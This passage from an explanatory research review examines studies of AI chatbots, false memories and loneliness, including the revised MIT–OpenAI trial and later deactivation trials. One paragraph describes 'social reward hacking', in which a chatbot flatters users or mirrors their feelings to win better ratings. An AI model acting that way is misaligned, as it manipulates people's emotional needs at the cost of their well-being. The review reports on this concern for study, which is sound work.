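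Pataranutaporn and colleagues propose labels that prompt people to think about accuracy, along with detection tools on social media, media literacy programs, disclosure rules for political campaigns and training for judges and police. They cite evidence that accuracy prompts reduce the sharing of misinformation, but this does not show that the prompts would prevent false memories. Their own results offer little support for literacy programs, since neither familiarity with AI filters nor skepticism towards the media significantly affected how many false memories people formed.

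Making people distrust AI may not be enough either. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* distinguishes trust in AI from reliance on a particular false claim, and in the witness experiment people's trust in the AI did not predict their false memories.

Chan's other suggestion, preserving the memory "as it was", looks more promising. If a phone kept the original picture beside the edited version and marked the differences, its owner could check a doubtful detail. None of the three experiments tested this. The marking would matter, because when Risko, Kelly and colleagues secretly altered people's stored lists, the people rarely noticed.

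### Editing memories as therapy

In the picture paper, the researchers also suggest using the effect to help people. A therapist could show a patient a series of pictures of a traumatic event, each edited to be slightly less distressing than the last, so that the patient builds calmer associations with it. They also propose improving someone's posture in a picture of a speech they gave, so that the person remembers the speech as more successful. The researchers want professional supervision for the therapeutic use and full disclosure for the edited speech pictures.

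They tested neither idea, and an increase in wrong answers about a stranger's wedding is not evidence of relief from trauma. Relief may not require a false memory. In *Effects of a Semantically Irrelevant Virtual Reality Experience on Memory and Emotion*, people watched a traumatic house fire, and some then had an unrelated experience in virtual reality. The virtual reality experience helped their emotions without significantly changing the accuracy of their memories, although the researchers cautioned that their memory test may not have been suitable.

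The researchers say the aim would be to help patients heal, "not to erase or completely falsify memories". That wording still allows partial falsification. The picture study suggests that disclosure might not prevent it, since people formed false memories from pictures they knew had been enhanced. A patient could consent to the treatment and years later be unable to tell which details came from the event and which from the therapist's software. If the event was a crime, the treatment could also damage the patient's testimony.

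## The 2025 MIT–OpenAI studies of loneliness and emotional dependence

A chatbot could harm people without telling them anything false, for instance if they came to rely on it instead of friends. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran two linked studies to look for this kind of harm and released them in spring 2025. One was a randomized trial, and the other examined how people ordinarily use ChatGPT.

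Chan is fifth of the 11 authors on the trial paper. The other paper, by Phang and colleagues, lists its four OpenAI authors as "primary" and its seven MIT authors, including Chan, as "contributing". MIT Media Lab's web listing for that paper omits Chan.

### The trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the trial, in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended, meaning about anything the person liked). This made nine conditions, with about 109 people in each.

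The team measured four outcomes by questionnaire.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, eight-item version | 1 to 4 |
| Social interaction with real people | Lubben Social Network Scale | 0 to 5 |
| Emotional dependence: feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed without it | Affective Dependence Scale | 1 to 5 |
| Problematic use: excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of life | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1 to 5 |

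Participants used the chatbot for an average of only 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes, below the minimum the researchers had asked for, while the two voice groups averaged 5.56 and 6.16.

### Two versions of the results

In the version released in March 2025, the team reported that voice chatbots seemed better than text chatbots at limiting loneliness and emotional dependence, but that this advantage faded among heavy users. Participants were on average less lonely after the study, but the team wrote that longer daily use could reinforce harms such as reduced contact with other people. Bloomberg and Forbes covered the findings.

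By October 2025 the team had posted a revised version with a different main result. They reported in the abstract that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions", meaning that neither the mode nor the kind of conversation significantly affected any of the four outcomes. Choosing to use the chatbot more was still correlated with worse outcomes, regardless of condition. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, also reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. The team did not explain in the abstract why the main result had changed.

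The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), still repeats the first version's account of voice. It summarizes the trial as showing that voice went with better emotional well-being "when controlling for usage duration", that is, among people who used the chatbot for the same length of time. That comparison can mislead here because the assigned mode itself changed how long people talked.

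Comparing only people who spent the same amount of time talking to a chatbot can make voice appear to reduce loneliness even if it has no effect. Suppose half the people in each group have a bad month, which makes them lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot. In the text group, they talk for six minutes a day and everyone else talks for four. Voice adds two minutes for everybody, so the figures in the voice group are eight and six. Among people who talked for six minutes, those in the text group are all having a bad month and those in the voice group are all having a normal one, so the voice users are less lonely. Comparing the whole groups would correctly show no effect, because equal numbers in each were having a bad month.

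The actual differences were smaller, at 1.2 and 1.8 minutes, so any distortion would be milder. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start, as the team did, would not remove it, since the bad month came later. Adjusting for minutes of use can also hide a real harm. If voice made people lonelier by getting them to talk longer, comparing people with equal minutes would remove the effect the researchers were looking for.

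The revised null result is therefore the one to use. With about 327 people in each mode, and starting scores that closely predicted final ones, a rough calculation suggests that the trial would usually have detected a difference in loneliness of little more than a tenth of a standard deviation. A large effect of voice is unlikely over four weeks at these levels of use, though a small one is still possible.

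### Heavy use and loneliness

The correlation with heavy use remained after the revision, but it is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial. The researchers randomly assigned the mode and topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and someone who is becoming lonelier may well talk for longer. For problematic use, the link is also partly circular, because people who use the chatbot more should score higher on a questionnaire about excessive use.

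In May 2025, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues made the point about reverse causality in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, which critiqued the first version. They thought it implausible that about five minutes of use a day could make people much lonelier, and more likely that distressed people sought out the chatbot. They recommended that future trials randomly assign the amount of use, which would show whether it affects loneliness.

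One of their arguments fails, however, because the team's analysis took starting loneliness scores into account. They imagine a participant, Jonny, who starts with the maximum score of 32, uses the chatbot heavily and improves to 22. They say the analysis would link his heavy use with loneliness because 22 is still fairly lonely. But with the coefficient that Ophir and colleagues quote, the analysis would have predicted a final score of about 30 for someone who began at 32. Jonny did much better than that, so he would count as evidence in the chatbot's favor. The analysis's real weakness is that adjusting for starting scores doesn't account for what happens to people during the month, or for everything about them that makes them likely to use a chatbot.

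Ophir and colleagues also wanted readers to treat the average fall in loneliness as the main finding, especially the fall with the engaging voice. The revision removed the part about voice. The rest of their argument has a more basic problem because every participant used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. Loneliness might have fallen over those four weeks anyway, because of the season, because the study gave people something to do, or because some people signed up when they were unusually lonely and then returned to normal.

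The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT makes people more or less lonely than not using it. If all nine conditions had helped people equally, or harmed them equally, the comparison between them would have looked the same. Ophir and colleagues accept a version of this point, writing that a lack of clear evidence of harm is not evidence of safety.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT outside the trial

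For the companion study, Phang and colleagues used a language model to analyze more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations without any person reading them. The model answered the same five broad questions about each conversation, covering signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and dependence. If it answered yes to one, it also answered related questions from a list of 20 narrower ones, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name like "honey". The model made about 36 million judgments. The researchers had checked each question against only a small set of examples and expected the model to misjudge some individual conversations.

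They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud in real time. They compared "power users", who had ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, with a random sample of its users. Signs of emotion were generally more common in the power users' conversations, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. Most people's conversations were neutral or about practical tasks.

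The team also surveyed both groups and received 4,076 responses. Power users were slightly more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset when its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group saw it as a friend or preferred it to human company. The survey may have missed some of the most relevant users, because it appeared as an optional pop-up on ChatGPT's website and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

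In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotion appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. These people had chosen their mode, so the difference may arise because people who want to talk about a bad day prefer to speak, rather than because voice draws them into emotional conversations. When Fang and colleagues assigned the mode at random, they found no significant difference in emotional dependence.

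The companion study's most useful result is that emotional use was concentrated in a small group. An average across all users can look harmless while a few people have serious problems. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so a problem that affected one in a thousand would have affected 400,000 people. The study can't establish whether ChatGPT caused such problems or whether people already had them when they started using it.

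### The concern about exploiting emotional needs

Phang and colleagues connect their work to what they call social reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits social cues to get better ratings from users. For example, it might flatter people or mirror their feelings and way of speaking. This can happen without anyone intending it. If developers train a chatbot on users' ratings, and users rate warmth and agreement highly, training will favor those habits whether or not they are good for the user. Phang and colleagues warn that an emotionally engaging chatbot "may manipulate users' socioaffective needs" (roughly, their needs for company and emotional support) at the expense of their long-term well-being.

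This kind of manipulation would not require a false memory or even a false statement, but these two studies provide little evidence for it. The companion study could measure how often ChatGPT used pet names or asked personal questions, but not whether this made people return more often or feel worse. The closest test was the trial's engaging voice, which did not significantly increase dependence in the revised analysis. But an expressive voice is a mild version of what the researchers feared, and they did not test a chatbot designed to keep people talking or to discourage them from leaving.

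OpenAI has since taken some steps on emotional reliance, starting in August 2025 with reminders to take a break during long sessions. That October, in a post about sensitive conversations, it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users by then, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. The estimate fits the earlier finding of a small group of intense users, but it relies on OpenAI's own definitions and covers only signs that appear in conversations, so it may miss someone who has stopped calling friends and never mentions it to ChatGPT. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

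### Later trials and surveys

Other researchers have since run trials with a comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, which the MIT–OpenAI trial lacked. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes one in which, every day for two weeks, 296 first-semester university students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

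Guingrich and Graziano reached a similar result in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

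These trials give little support to the idea that using a chatbot for a few weeks either relieves or causes loneliness. But the researchers assigned chatbot use to people who might not otherwise have wanted it. People who seek out a chatbot for company and keep using it for a year could respond differently.

Surveys can follow such people for longer but are worse at establishing causes. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes one by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. In each round, between 26% and 30% reported using chatbots socially. The results depended on how loneliness was measured. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection,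 people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The broader measure was more stable, so the survey supports the idea that loneliness leads to chatbot use at least as well as the idea that chatbot use leads to loneliness.

Three of the MIT researchers, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, also found no simple link between chatbot use and loneliness in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Their statistical model explained about half of the variation in loneliness, but the amount of use did not directly predict it.

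The most direct evidence that AI use can make people lonelier comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, a small effect close to the smallest that the MIT–OpenAI trial could reliably have detected.

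Productivity, rather than company, was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the team collected. Zhao and colleagues think the assistants had been replacing small exchanges with other people. Participants who gave up AI for two weeks reported seeing more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. If this explanation is right, a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier without any emotional attachment, because it is a convenient place to ask questions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for companion chatbots, linking sustained use to lower well-being through less contact with people.

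The experiment doesn't confirm the link with heavy use that Fang and colleagues reported. People who had spent more time with AI each day gained no more from giving it up than lighter users, although those who had held a ChatGPT account longer did gain more. Giving up AI also had no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, and people who give something up may expect to feel better for it. Zhao and colleagues report that the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment ended, but only 442 of the 625 participants answered that final survey. Response rates also differed between the groups, at 76% for the two-week group and 66% for the one-day group, so the evidence for a lasting benefit is weaker than the evidence for the initial one.
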